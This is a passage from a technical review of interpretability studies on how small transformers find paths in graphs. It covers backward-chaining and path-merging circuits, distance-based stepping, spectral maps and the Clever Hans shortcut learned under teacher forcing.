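Suppose the model is at node 7, which has children 3 and 5, and every effect has size one. Node 3 is a leaf, while node 5 leads to 2 and then to 8. The edge 5→2 raises 5 and lowers 2, and the edge 2→8 raises 2 and lowers 8. The heads skip both edges out of 7. Node 5 ends at +1, nodes 3 and 2 at 0, and nodes 8 and 7 at −1. The model chooses 5 without any information about where the goal is.

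This guess is often right on long paths. A path of ten edges in a tree of 16 nodes leaves only five nodes for side branches, and many of those will be leaves attached directly to the path. A child that has children of its own is therefore probably the next node on the path.

The penalty on nodes already in the path is a learned counterpart of marking them as visited, which the forward head in Ma and Sojoudi's two-head construction does by subtracting c₁. The penalty is useful even though the path never turns back. An earlier node with two children gets a boost from both outgoing edges and a reduction from only one incoming edge, so without the penalty the fallback could favour a node that the model has already passed. But the penalty isn't a full record of a search, since a path output contains no abandoned branches.

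Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the scrubbing test without swapping what the last two heads read from the registers and the ends of edges. The model then kept most of its performance on paths of every length. This shows where the remaining information enters, but it doesn't test the exact arithmetic of the fallback, because the experiment didn't swap those contributions.

They trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that the model uses similar mechanisms with different registers for other orders.

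### What the written nodes contribute

This model repeats almost all of its search within each forward pass. After it writes 5, layer 1 copies the goal to the new position and the heads climb from the goal again, this time to find the child of 5 instead of the child of 7. The path so far contributes little apart from the current node and the penalty on earlier nodes.

Writing out the nodes makes the remaining task easier because each correct step leaves one fewer edge to the goal. On a path of nine edges, the first four moves start more than five edges from the goal and may depend on registers or the fallback. From the fifth move onward, backward chaining alone is enough.

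### Merging reachable sets

Saparov and colleagues found a method that covers distance much faster, in models with a rather different set-up. They used directed acyclic graphs, in which a node can have several parents, so even the route back from the goal can fork. Their model outputs only the next node and has no causal mask. They gave it *one-hot* embeddings, in which each node name and each position has its own coordinate, to make its internals easier to read. The model has six layers with one head each, like Brinkmann and colleagues' model, and reads graphs of up to 41 nodes.

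Instead of starting with a hypothesis about each head, they reconstructed a *computation graph* for each input, which records which positions pass information to which others and why. The procedure has four main stages:

1. In the last layer, they change each attention weight at the final position, once to zero and once to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's original answer by more than 0.4, they mark that attention operation as important.
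2. They make the same changes in earlier layers and mark the operations that affect either the answer or an important operation in the last layer.
3. To explain an important operation, they replace one node name in the input with an unused name, or erase the code for one position. They hold attention in the earlier layers fixed and measure how much the match between query and key changes. A large change means that the operation depends on that name or position.
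4. Starting from layer 1, they check whether each position could already have received the information that an operation depends on. They keep the operations that pass this check and connect to the final answer.

They increase attention weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a token attends strongly to every position except one, and the low weight on that position carries the information.

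The reconstructed graphs pointed to path merging. Each node's vector holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and the model expands these sets for all nodes at the same time. When one node copies from another at the edge of its own set, it gains everything that the other node can reach. Suppose a graph contains the chain 7→5→2→8→4→6→1→3→9, and each node's set initially contains itself and its child. If every merge is as large as possible, the set at node 7 grows like this:

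| Merging layer | Node 7 copies from | Set copied | Farthest node in 7's set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before merging | none | none | 5 | 1 |
| first | 5 | {5, 2} | 2 | 2 |
| second | 2 | {2, 8, 4} | 4 | 4 |
| third | 4 | {4, 6, 1, 3, 9} | 9 | 8 |

Three merging layers cover eight edges because the nodes further along the chain are also expanding their sets. Climbing one edge per layer would take eight layers. The model could also merge backward, with each node storing the nodes that can reach it.

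Saparov and colleagues looked for this algorithm in 2,000 inputs the model had not trained on, 100 for each lookahead. They counted an input as explained only if every node on the path had an unbroken chain of merges carrying its information to the final position. They found such chains for almost all inputs in the trained models but not in a control model with random weights.

The control shows that the procedure doesn't find path merging in every network. A more demanding control would be a network that solves the task by another known method, since a random network can't solve it. The criterion also establishes that a complete chain of merges exists, but it doesn't test whether the model could succeed using that chain alone. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it measures how much of the model's performance the proposed mechanism preserves. Saparov and colleagues discard operations that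 don't fit their categories, and they acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

The analysis also showed that many merges are not *maximal*, meaning that they don't combine the largest sets available at that layer. For example, if node 1 holds {1, 2}, copying {2, 3} from node 2 adds node 3 to its set, but copying only {2} adds nothing. In the table, node 7 would reach six edges instead of eight if the third merge copied {4, 6, 1} from node 4.

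Training gives a six-layer model little reason to make every merge maximal, because five perfect doublings would reach 32 edges and the longest lookahead that fits into the input is 20. But smaller merges can leave a model unable to solve harder graphs. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer. A reach of 8 isn't enough for its training graphs, so perfect doubling would have taken it to 16. A model can therefore learn a general method without applying it much further than its training required.

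### Why the two circuits differ

Both circuits search before the model writes anything, and they merge stored stretches of path. But Brinkmann and colleagues found merging only as a supplement to a slower climb, while Saparov and colleagues found it throughout the graph.

The causal mask is one plausible reason. It prevents edges early in the list from attending to later ones, so most nodes can't collect everything reachable from them. Even the registers can use only the edges that precede them. Without a mask, every position can take part in merging from the first layer onward.

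The type of graph may also matter. In a tree, a single position can climb from the goal without tracking alternatives, and five edges are enough for many paths in a tree of 16 nodes. If nodes had several parents, that position would need to follow a growing number of routes. The two studies differ in the mask, the graphs, the embeddings and the output, so we can't tell which of these determines the circuit.

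### Evidence from decoder-only models

Dai and colleagues found a simpler kind of merging in five-layer models with a causal mask. They used *circuit tracing*, which trains sparse substitutes, called transcoders, for the feed-forward networks and maps how the transcoders' features contribute to a prediction. In one example, the start is 4, the goal is 7 and the path is 4 5 7. When the model is about to write 5, the trace shows it combining the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7).

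Where the merging happens depends on the graph. When 40% of the possible edges were present, the model gathered many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2. At 60%, it relied more on layer 3. In a related task, where each node also carries a label, most merging took place in layer 3, including 222 of the 264 merges recorded for edges.

The example path has only two edges, so it can't show whether repeated merging doubles the model's reach. The models also partly memorise the larger graph behind their prompts. When Dai and colleagues gave a trained model only a node's name, without an edge list, it could name that node's neighbours. In models with wider vectors, the embeddings alone encoded these neighbours. An edge in the circuit may therefore come from the weights as well as from the prompt.

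Work from 2026 includes a smaller and cleaner version of backward chaining. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained two-layer models on path-star graphs with two arms of three nodes each, the same shape as the running example. They used *multi-token prediction*, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once from the same prefix. Their prompts have no markers between edges, and the last two tokens are the goal and the start. For the running example, the prompt could be:

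5 2 7 3 3 9 7 5 2 7

In layer 1, attention copies the goal, 2, to the final 7 right after it, and copies the 5 in the edge list to the 2 right after it. In layer 2, the final position carries the goal, so it matches the 2 in the edge list and copies the 5 stored there. The 2 in the second-to-last position would also match, so the circuit needs a negative weight to exclude it. The task requires only this one deduction step.

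The trained model's attention was sharp at the two positions this circuit needs in layer 1 and diffuse elsewhere. To get such a clear picture, however, Huang and colleagues had removed many of the connections in an ordinary transformer. They also trained a standard model with eight layers and eight heads on path-star graphs with five arms of five nodes, and it reached 100% accuracy. When it chose the leading node, its attention fell mainly on the goal in layers 3 and 4. A model of the same size with ordinary next-token training attended mostly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8, and got 20% of new graphs right, the rate expected from guessing among five arms.

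We would expect a backward search to begin with attention to the goal. But the attention maps are averages over all heads and 544 examples, and they don't show the later climbs from node to node. They are consistent with backward chaining in the larger model, but they don't establish the whole circuit.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained eight-layer models with one head per layer to output only the leading node of a path-star graph. They measured what share of the attention to edges fell on the arm containing the goal. Attention spread evenly over d arms would give a share of 1/d. The models failed on arms of five nodes, where the shares for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly 1/d.

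On shorter arms of four nodes, the models that succeeded with three or more arms put much more attention on the correct arm than an even split would give it. Their attention also followed the path backward from the goal across the layers. But with two arms, attention stayed evenly split even in a model that solved the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that this model follows one arm forward and picks the other if it doesn't find the goal. If so, models that answer equally well can search in opposite directions. Both interpretations are tentative because the researchers measured attention without intervening on it.

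### Models trained on full search traces

Nobody appears to have published a circuit for a model trained on full search traces over graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models to continue DFS traces, but they report circuit analysis only for models that predict the next node on the path. So we don't know whether a trained DFS model subtracts visited nodes, as Ma and Sojoudi's construction does.

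Behavioural tests give some clues about these circuits. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the order in which DFS visits the nodes of a tree. Before returning to a parent, the model must check whether it has visited all of a node's children, whose names may be scattered over a long trace. On trees with one root and k leaves, the accuracy of this check fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is the chance of retrieving one child correctly. If r were 0.99, accuracy would be 96% with four children and 53% with 64.

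This pattern suggests that the models retrieve each visited child separately and can fail at each retrieval. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, one head adds up all the visits at once, which avoids these failures. When Phua and colleagues rewrote the traces so that each step listed the children already visited, depth-first search became as easy to learn as breadth-first search. The rule for using this information had not changed, so the difficulty had been in collecting it from the trace.

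They found another problem in tasks such as graph colouring and logic puzzles, where the model had to decide whether to continue or backtrack. Even when each step contained the full current state, models could make different decisions in identical states if the earlier steps differed. An exact search procedure would ignore those steps. Blocking attention to them removed the inconsistency, which suggests that the full trace can distort a trained model's decisions as well as serve as its memory.

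The closest study of a model's internals is on Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solving traces that include guesses, failed branches and backtracking. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes on the middle layers could read which digits were present in every row, column and box, even as the trace grew. When the researchers edited this information to mark a digit as already placed, the model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases.

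They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. Disabling the neurons for a cell cut the probability of the correct placement by 0.59 on average. This explains how the model makes forced moves, but not how it chooses a guess or restores the earlier state of the board after a guess fails. Those steps correspond to branching and backtracking in a graph search.

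Researchers also can't assume that a model uses its written search to find the answer. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment with models trained on mazes to write a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and then the path. Their accuracy stayed high even when each maze in the training data was paired with a trace from a different maze. A model trained on such traces must find the path in some way that doesn't depend on a valid written search.

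A direct test for DFS on graphs would be to edit the model's record of the trace. In the running example, a model that has written 7 3 9 3 7 should move to 5. If it tracks visited nodes by subtracting them, patching out the written 3s should make 3 a candidate again. Repeating the test at a node with many children would show whether the model accounts for every child it has visited or only the most recent ones.

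## Circuits that step towards the goal by a learned distance

Some trained models write correct paths without searching at each step. If a model's vectors reflect how far apart the nodes are, the model can repeatedly move to the neighbour closest to the goal. Khona and colleagues found the clearest case in models that learn one fixed 200-node graph and store it in their weights.

### Adding two vectors

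To find the circuit, Khona and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. As it wrote a path, its attention fell mainly on the goal and the current node. They condensed this behaviour into a simple rule:

1. Take the value vectors of the goal and the current node.
2. Add them.
3. Write the node whose token embedding has the largest inner product with the sum.

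The score of a node x therefore has two terms:

score(x) = v_current · e_x + v_goal · e_x,

where e_x is the token embedding of x. The first term can favour children of the current node, and the second can favour nodes near the goal.

The running example has edges 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2. Suppose the model is at node 7 and the goal is 2. With made-up vectors v_current = (3, 0) and v_goal = (−1, 2), the scores are:

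| Node x | Embedding | Current-node term | Goal term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The current-node term is equally high for both children of 7. The goal term is highest for the goal itself and falls with distance, to 1 for node 5 and 0 for node 7. Only node 5 scores well on both terms, so the model writes 5. For the next step, it keeps the goal vector and replaces the vector for 7 with the one for 5.

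The two terms must be balanced. If v_current were only (0.5, 0), node 2 would score 2.5 and node 5 would score 1.5, so the model would write 7 2, which uses an edge that doesn't exist. Without the goal term, nodes 3 and 5 would tie.

On 500 start–goal pairs held out of training, the rule found a valid path 99.8% of the time and the full model 99.6%. Many pairs have several valid paths, so the rule and the model could have similar accuracy but choose different paths. Khona and colleagues compared their paths on 2,000 pairs, and over 75% were identical. The two value vectors are enough to find a path, but the paths that differed suggest that something else also affects which one the model writes.

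They also tested whether the goal term reflects distance. The inner product between the goal's value vector and a node's embedding fell as the average path length between the goal and the node grew, with a slope of −0.106. The slope depends on the scale of the vectors, so it shows the direction of the relationship but not its strength.

When the embedding width reached about 20, which is surprisingly small, the one-layer model went rather abruptly from failing on held-out pairs to solving all of them. At that width, 200 nodes have about 4,000 embedding entries in total, far fewer than the 40,000 ordered pairs of nodes, so the model can't have a separate weight for every pair.

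### Behaviour that fits the rule

Khona and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on two-layer models, so the one-layer circuit is a likely but unproven explanation for the results below.

The models' paths were shorter on average than the actual paths between the same nodes, as we would expect if children nearer the goal score higher. This doesn't show that the models found the shortest paths.

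During training, the models first learned to avoid false edges. They did not begin to get much better at reaching the goal until about the 200th optimisation step. This order makes sense if the current-node term forms before the goal term. Every training path shows the model edges that exist, but the model has to combine many paths to learn how close a node is to a goal.

The distance rule also suggests why writing out the path helped most when training paths were short, which Khona and colleagues tested on a graph with ten layers of 20 nodes. A model that writes the path only has to rank the neighbours correctly at each step, and each good step brings it closer to the distances covered in training. The advantage over answering immediately shrank when they added edges, which made short routes more common.

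Another experiment tested longer plans. The model memorised ten subgraphs, and example paths in the prompt showed how some of them were linked. It could cross the subgraphs in new orders, but only with up to four subgraphs between the first and the last, the most it had seen in training. Attention maps suggested that it treated the links between subgraphs as intermediate goals. If so, the model generalised better at stepping towards a goal than at keeping track of a growing list of goals.

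### Reachability that the training paths never show

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, analysed a similar rule mathematically. Their models also learn one fixed graph and receive only a start and a goal in the prompt. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the score of a next node k is

score(k) = A(i, k) + R(j, k),

where i is the current node and j is the goal. The table A can record which edges exist, and R can record which nodes lead to the goal. Unlike the goal term in the previous rule, R need not contain distances. If both tables are complete, the model can pick any child that leads to the goal, and in an acyclic graph this always produces a valid path.

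But ordinary next-token training doesn't complete R. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss for an entry R(j, k) is

(how often the model predicts k on paths to j) − (how often k is the next node on those paths).

The first part sums the model's probabilities over the training data. If k never appears as a next node on a training path to j, the second part is zero and the gradient is positive. Training then keeps lowering the entry, even if k leads to j. If k does appear, the gradient becomes negative once the entry is very low, and training raises it again. A learns the edges in the same way.

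Suppose the graph contains 7→5→2→8 and 7→3, and the training paths include 7 5 2 and 5 2 8. At test time, the model has to find a path from 7 to 8. Table A gives high scores to 3 and 5, the children of 7. Table R gives high scores to 2 and 8, which have appeared as next nodes on the way to 8, but not to 5, which has appeared only as the start of such a path. No node scores high in both tables, although the training paths contain every edge the model needs.

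Trained models behaved much as this analysis predicts. In standard one-layer transformers on graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, almost all attention fell on the goal. The weights for nodes that could reach the goal but never did in training were almost the same as those for nodes that couldn't reach it.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) puts accuracy at over 90% when the start or one of its children had appeared as a next node on a training path to the goal, but about 60% when the nearest such node was two steps away. Wang and colleagues found that even a model with six layers and six heads still had the problem.

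Khona and colleagues didn't sort their test pairs this way, so the 99.6% they report isn't necessarily a counterexample. In their main comparisons, the training data included every path between 20% of the connected pairs. Those paths pass through many nodes on the way to each goal, so many held-out pairs were probably easy by this measure. Their experiment with short training paths is better evidence that a model can join familiar paths, because the test pairs were farther apart than any pair in training.

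Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the *ALPINE* models trained only on paths and never memorised individual edges. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a ten-node experiment by Wang and colleagues, every training set included each edge as a path of its own, and the simplified model still learned only the reachability present in its training data. However, that model had a separate weight for every pair of nodes, so no shared embedding let learning about one pair help with another.

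Zhong and colleagues prove that, in a similar simplified model, training to predict the node two steps ahead as well as the next one can fill in missing reachability. If node 2 lies two steps ahead on a path to 8, the extra loss can raise the goal score of every node with a learned edge into 2, even one never seen on a path to 8. The same updates can create false edges, but in their experiments the gain in reachability outweighed the harm from these edges.

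### When training produces a useful map

In some graphs, a model could determine reachability by comparing the nodes' coordinates. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) studies *grid graphs*, in which each node can be given k coordinates such that u reaches v exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of u. In two dimensions, (1, 1) reaches (2, 3), but (1, 3) doesn't reach (2, 2) because its second coordinate is larger.

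Four-layer transformers were trained to predict whether one node in a fixed graph could reach another, without writing a path. On a two-dimensional grid with 100 nodes, accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly perfect. Grids with more dimensions were harder, especially those with five. On these harder grids, increasing the size of the graph helped more than increasing the size of the model.

Graphs made of many separate chains were also hard. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% on 50-node graphs and 80% on 100-node graphs, but close to 100% on graphs with 200 or more nodes. Widening the embeddings from 32 to 1,024 didn't help on the 100-node graph.

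Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because they don't fit easily into a low-dimensional space. But by their own definition, two dimensions are always enough. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one solution is:

- A (1, 4), B (2, 5), C (3, 6)
- D (4, 1), E (5, 2), F (6, 3)

Both coordinates rise along each chain. From a node in one chain to a node in another, one coordinate always rises and the other falls, so neither node appears to reach the other. The same pattern works for any number of chains, so a simple map exists, but training doesn't always find it.

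The paper's other explanation, a lack of data, fits the results better. With ten chains, each node shares its chain with 9 others in a graph of 100 nodes, but with 79 others in a graph of 800. Longer chains therefore give the model many more examples of how the nodes in a chain relate.

A path-star graph poses a similar problem, because removing its start node leaves only separate chains. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' largest graph has thousands of arms, yet their models could predict the leading node for unseen arms. So a model can sometimes learn a useful map even when there are many components. These models had to match the two ends of an arm, and they trained on the edges themselves instead of yes-or-no answers about reachability.

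Training on edges alone brought the two ends of each arm closer together. After further training on some of the leading nodes, the model could predict other leading nodes with high accuracy. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task. The large graphs also required training on edges in both directions, presumably because the model has to relate the end of an arm back to its beginning.

It is unclear why the map forms. A model could instead give every node an arbitrary vector and store the edges in a lookup table. On a tiny path-star graph, wide models learned such a table in two steps of gradient descent, while the map took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also calculate that for sparse graphs the map isn't substantially more compact than the table.

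They trace part of the answer to the *graph Laplacian*, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly along edges, so nearby nodes get similar values. In a very simple two-layer network, the learned embeddings lined up with these eigenvectors, even when the network had room for many more dimensions. Whether the same process explains the maps in transformers is an open question.

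Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that a map doesn't always form. They trained transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 60 nodes, or to predict each next node in an eight-node walk. The models did this almost perfectly on every type of graph. The table gives the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the models' final-layer vectors, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

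| Graph | Trained on single steps | Trained on walks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Every node has three neighbours | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world (mostly local edges, some random long ones) | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues argue that chains and cycles let the model use arbitrary codes, because many nodes play interchangeable roles in the task. The model can therefore memorize every edge without learning a useful distance.

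The low correlations don't rule out every kind of map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe a zigzag arrangement in which neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together. It encodes the graph's structure, but a test for closeness between neighbours could miss it. Also, one group measured final-layer vectors and the other measured token embeddings.

### Building the map from the prompt

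A transformer can navigate by distance without having memorised the graph. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) gave their models a new graph in every prompt, as a shuffled edge list with randomly assigned node names, and tested them on graphs absent from the training data. The graphs were undirected and connected, with three to ten nodes, and the models had to write a shortest path. Two-layer models reached 99.42% accuracy, while one-layer models couldn't learn the task.

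These models seem to compare edges instead of nodes. The first layer builds a vector for each edge at the marker that follows it in the list. In the second layer, one head attends to the edges that touch the current node and another to the edges that touch the goal. The current-node head also gives less weight to the edge the model just used, which may prevent the model from going straight back.

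Cohen and colleagues interpreted the edge vectors using the *line graph*, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. In a model with four heads, distances between edge vectors correlated at 0.92 with distances computed from the eigenvectors of the line graph's Laplacian, scaled to adjust for each node's number of neighbours.

They turned this into an algorithm called *Spectral Line Navigation*. At each step, it compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, finds the closest pair, and moves along the current node's edge in that pair. If we ignore the directions of the edges in the running example, the first useful eigenvector gives them these values:

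| Edge | Value |
|---|---|
| 3–9 | 0.58 |
| 7–3 | 0.41 |
| 7–5 | −0.41 |
| 5–2 | −0.58 |

From node 7, the algorithm compares the edges 7–3 and 7–5 with 5–2, the only edge at the goal. The difference is 0.99 for 7–3 and 0.17 for 7–5, so it moves to node 5, along the edge with the smaller difference.

The algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, almost the same as the model. This figure is less impressive because the number of eigenvectors varied between graphs. One was enough for about 80% of them, and the others needed more. Similar accuracy also doesn't establish that the model and the algorithm choose the same paths.

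A prediction about model width provides further support. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that a model needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges to represent the line graph fully, and a ten-node graph can have 45 edges. A model of width 64 learned the task, while one of width 32 failed. Training at width 32 succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges but failed when they had up to 35. However, other methods that store each edge separately might need a similar width.

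The errors also fit a distance rule. These two-layer models made the most errors when several other routes were nearly as short as the best one. Longer paths weren't consistently harder, whereas a model that chained backward one edge per layer would run out of layers on long paths.

The weakest part of the evidence is how the paper measures the map. It averages distances between edge vectors over 100 shuffled and renamed versions of each graph, partly to compensate for the causal mask. The model receives only one version at a time, so the map it uses may be much less accurate than the averaged one. The paper also doesn't test whether altering the edge vectors changes the model's choices.

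### Planning or heuristic

When the graph is fixed, the model's weights come to act like a routing table during training, so at each step the model only has to compare a few stored vectors. This works well if the table is accurate. But the model doesn't work out where a choice leads, and it can fail on pairs of nodes that require it to combine familiar paths in a new way. The method therefore seems better described as a heuristic than as planning.

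The models in *Spectral Journey* are closer to planning because they have to work out distances for a graph they have never seen. But the method the paper proposes they use doesn't follow any route to the goal before choosing a node. Each graph also has at most ten nodes, so an approximate distance may be good enough to hide the difference.

Graphs with misleading distances would help show whether a model searches or relies on approximate distance. For instance, the current node could have one child that shares many neighbours with the goal but has no route to it, and another that looks farther away but leads there. A model that searches should choose the second child, while one that relies on approximate distance would often choose the first.

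Another test would be to add one shortcut edge between distant parts of the graph. A model that searches should use the shortcut wherever it helps, as soon as it has learned the edge or read it in the prompt. A model with a memorised map might need to move many embeddings first, so its routes would improve only gradually.

Researchers could also intervene on the one-layer model by replacing the goal's value vector with another node's and leaving everything else unchanged. The distance rule predicts exactly which node the model should then write next. Moving one neighbour's output embedding towards the goal's value vector should make the model choose that neighbour more often, even if it leads to a dead end.

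## The shortcut learned under teacher forcing

The circuits and maps described so far come mostly from models that learned to choose the right branch. Ordinary training can fail to teach this, even on a path-star graph, where the model has only one choice to make. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained on these graphs follow edges almost perfectly but pick an arm at random. They give an argument for why this happens and test it with experiments.

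### Two different failures

A model whose small errors pile up during generation still predicts the right next token at nearly every step. A program that checks its output and goes back after a mistake could therefore recover the correct answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this wouldn't work if training never produced an accurate next-token predictor.

Either failure can occur without the other. A model that picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly makes its only real mistake at the leading node. Given the correct leading node, it gets the rest of the path right. A model that is 99% accurate at every node has learned the task, but will often make a mistake somewhere on a long path.

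Bachmann and Nagarajan measured how much errors accumulate in this task by giving a small transformer the correct leading node and letting it write the rest of the path. Its accuracy barely fell, even on paths of length 40, so accumulating errors explain almost none of the failure on path-star graphs.

### What the revealed answer makes easy

In the running example, the model can find the 2 by edge lookup from the revealed 5, but to choose the 5 itself it has to trace back from the goal. That takes only one step, which is easy to learn, so the problem appears only on longer arms. Suppose we add two nodes to each arm, giving 7 5 2 8 4 and 7 3 9 1 6, and make 4 the goal. The model can now predict each node in two ways:

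| Answer so far | Next node | From the revealed answer | From the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | two candidates, 3 and 5 | three lookups back from the goal |
| 7 5 | 2 | edge lookup from 5 | two lookups back |
| 7 5 2 | 8 | edge lookup from 2 | one lookup back |
| 7 5 2 8 | 4 | edge lookup from 8 | copy the goal |

For every node after the 5, the revealed answer allows an easier method. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping its hoof. The horse was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer, which correspond here to the revealed nodes, and it answered wrongly when he was absent.

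Most known shortcuts in language models link the prompt to the answer and fail when the test problems differ from the training problems, such as by being longer. The Clever Hans shortcut links one part of the answer to the next, and the model can use it only because it is given the earlier part during training. More data doesn't help rule out this shortcut, because edge lookup gives the correct later nodes in every possible training example.

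Frydenlund tracked the order in which a small transformer learned the nodes, on graphs with three arms of five nodes. The model first learned to copy the start node and then the goal, which always come first and last in the answer. It then learned the other nodes after the leading node through edge lookup. Its accuracy on the leading node rose only for the training graphs, which it was memorising, and stayed at chance for new ones.

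### One node left to teach the search

If the model gives the correct token a probability P, the gradient pushes that token's score up by an amount proportional to 1−P. Once edge lookup works, P is close to 1 for every later node, so these nodes have almost no further influence on training. That leaves the leading node, where a model that divides its probability evenly between the d leading nodes has a loss of ln d, or about 0.69 with two arms.

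Predicting the later nodes could have trained the model to search backward. In the last column of the table, predicting 8 takes one lookup, predicting 2 takes two and predicting 5 takes three, and each search builds on the one before. A model that relies on edge lookup doesn't have to learn the shorter searches, so it must learn the longest one from the leading node alone.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is extremely hard because the feedback is all or nothing. They suppose the model builds its search from a set C of candidate subroutines. One candidate might find a node in the edge list and copy the token just before it, which gives the node's parent. Another might copy the token three places before, which usually gives an unrelated node. If even one step uses the wrong subroutine, the search ends at an arbitrary node. An algorithm with one wrong step therefore scores no better than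 one with every step wrong, so the feedback doesn't show which steps to keep.

If the search composes l subroutines, one for each step back, there are |C|^l possible combinations, and by their proposition, learning from the leading node alone takes time of at least that order. With ten candidates, the three steps in the example give 1,000 combinations, and the 18 steps needed for an arm of 20 nodes give 10¹⁸. If each node along the way provided its own feedback, the learner could work out one step at a time, with at most 30 trials for three steps and 180 for 18.

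The proposition depends on several assumptions, which Bachmann and Nagarajan list:

- The model has no head start from earlier training on step-by-step path finding.
- It has no strong preference for repeating one subroutine at every step. With such a preference, it would need to try only about |C| options.
- The graph is too large for the model to memorise solutions.
- The path is long enough for the number of combinations to become a problem.

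The second assumption is the most doubtful, because backward search on a path-star graph repeats the same lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also acknowledge that the task has parallel solutions, which may not require the model to learn a sequence of separate steps. Path merging, which Saparov and colleagues found in trained models, is one such solution. The proposition gives a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that a transformer trained by gradient descent must fail.

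The third assumption may not hold for the smallest graph in their experiments. They point out that a model could ignore the node names and memorise where the answer appears in the edge list for each order of the edges. Two arms of five nodes have eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders. A training set of 200,000 graphs would cover nearly all of them, about five times each. Models trained the ordinary way still did no better than guessing on this graph.

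### The experiment

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept d and l fixed within each experiment, so the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. Only the node names, the order of the edges and the position of the goal's arm in the list varied. They used 200,000 training graphs and drew the node names from 100 values. With two arms of five nodes, this allows more than 10¹⁷ labelled graphs, so a model can't succeed by remembering particular ones. The largest graph, with 20 arms of five nodes, has 81 nodes and uses most of the 100 names.

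*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that a fixed training set makes the task harder than drawing new graphs for every batch. This difference matters when comparing these results with later ones.

They tested three models:

- GPT-Mini, a transformer with 12 layers and six heads per layer, trained from scratch
- GPT-2 large, a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text
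- Mamba, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention, also trained from scratch

Some networks begin to generalise only long after they have fitted their training data. To rule this out, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs (passes through the data). GPT-2 large usually fitted its training data within about ten epochs.

### A random arm, followed to the end

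The researchers made three measurements on new graphs, and the table gives two of them. The first number in each cell is the percentage of paths that the model writes entirely correctly. To test whether the model has learned the shortcut, the researchers insert a randomly chosen leading node and check whether the model follows that arm to its end, even when the arm doesn't contain the goal. The second number is the percentage of these arms that the model follows exactly.

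| Graph | Guessing | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 / 99.7 | 48.9 / 99.8 | 48.5 / 97.6 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 / 100 | 49.2 / 99.7 | 48.7 / 98.3 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 / 100 | 19.4 / 100 | 20.2 / 99.5 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 / 99.8 | 10.3 / 99.8 | 9.3 / 95.9 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

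The third measurement, accuracy on the leading node alone, was also close to 1/d for two, three, five and ten arms. Together, the three measurements show that the models choose an arm no better than chance, then follow it almost without error.

A model that follows a wrong arm all the way ends on the wrong final node. A model that always copied the goal into last place, as Frydenlund's did early in training, would fail this test because it would write the goal instead of the last node on that arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models must therefore have been using edge lookup for the final node too by the end of their training.

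The graph with 20 arms doesn't fit the pattern. Bachmann and Nagarajan say all three models struggled even to fit the training data there, so it provides little evidence about the shortcut. The figures for GPT-2 large are also hard to reconcile. It wrote 3.5% of paths correctly, so it must be able to follow some arms, yet it scored 0.0% when the researchers chose the arm.

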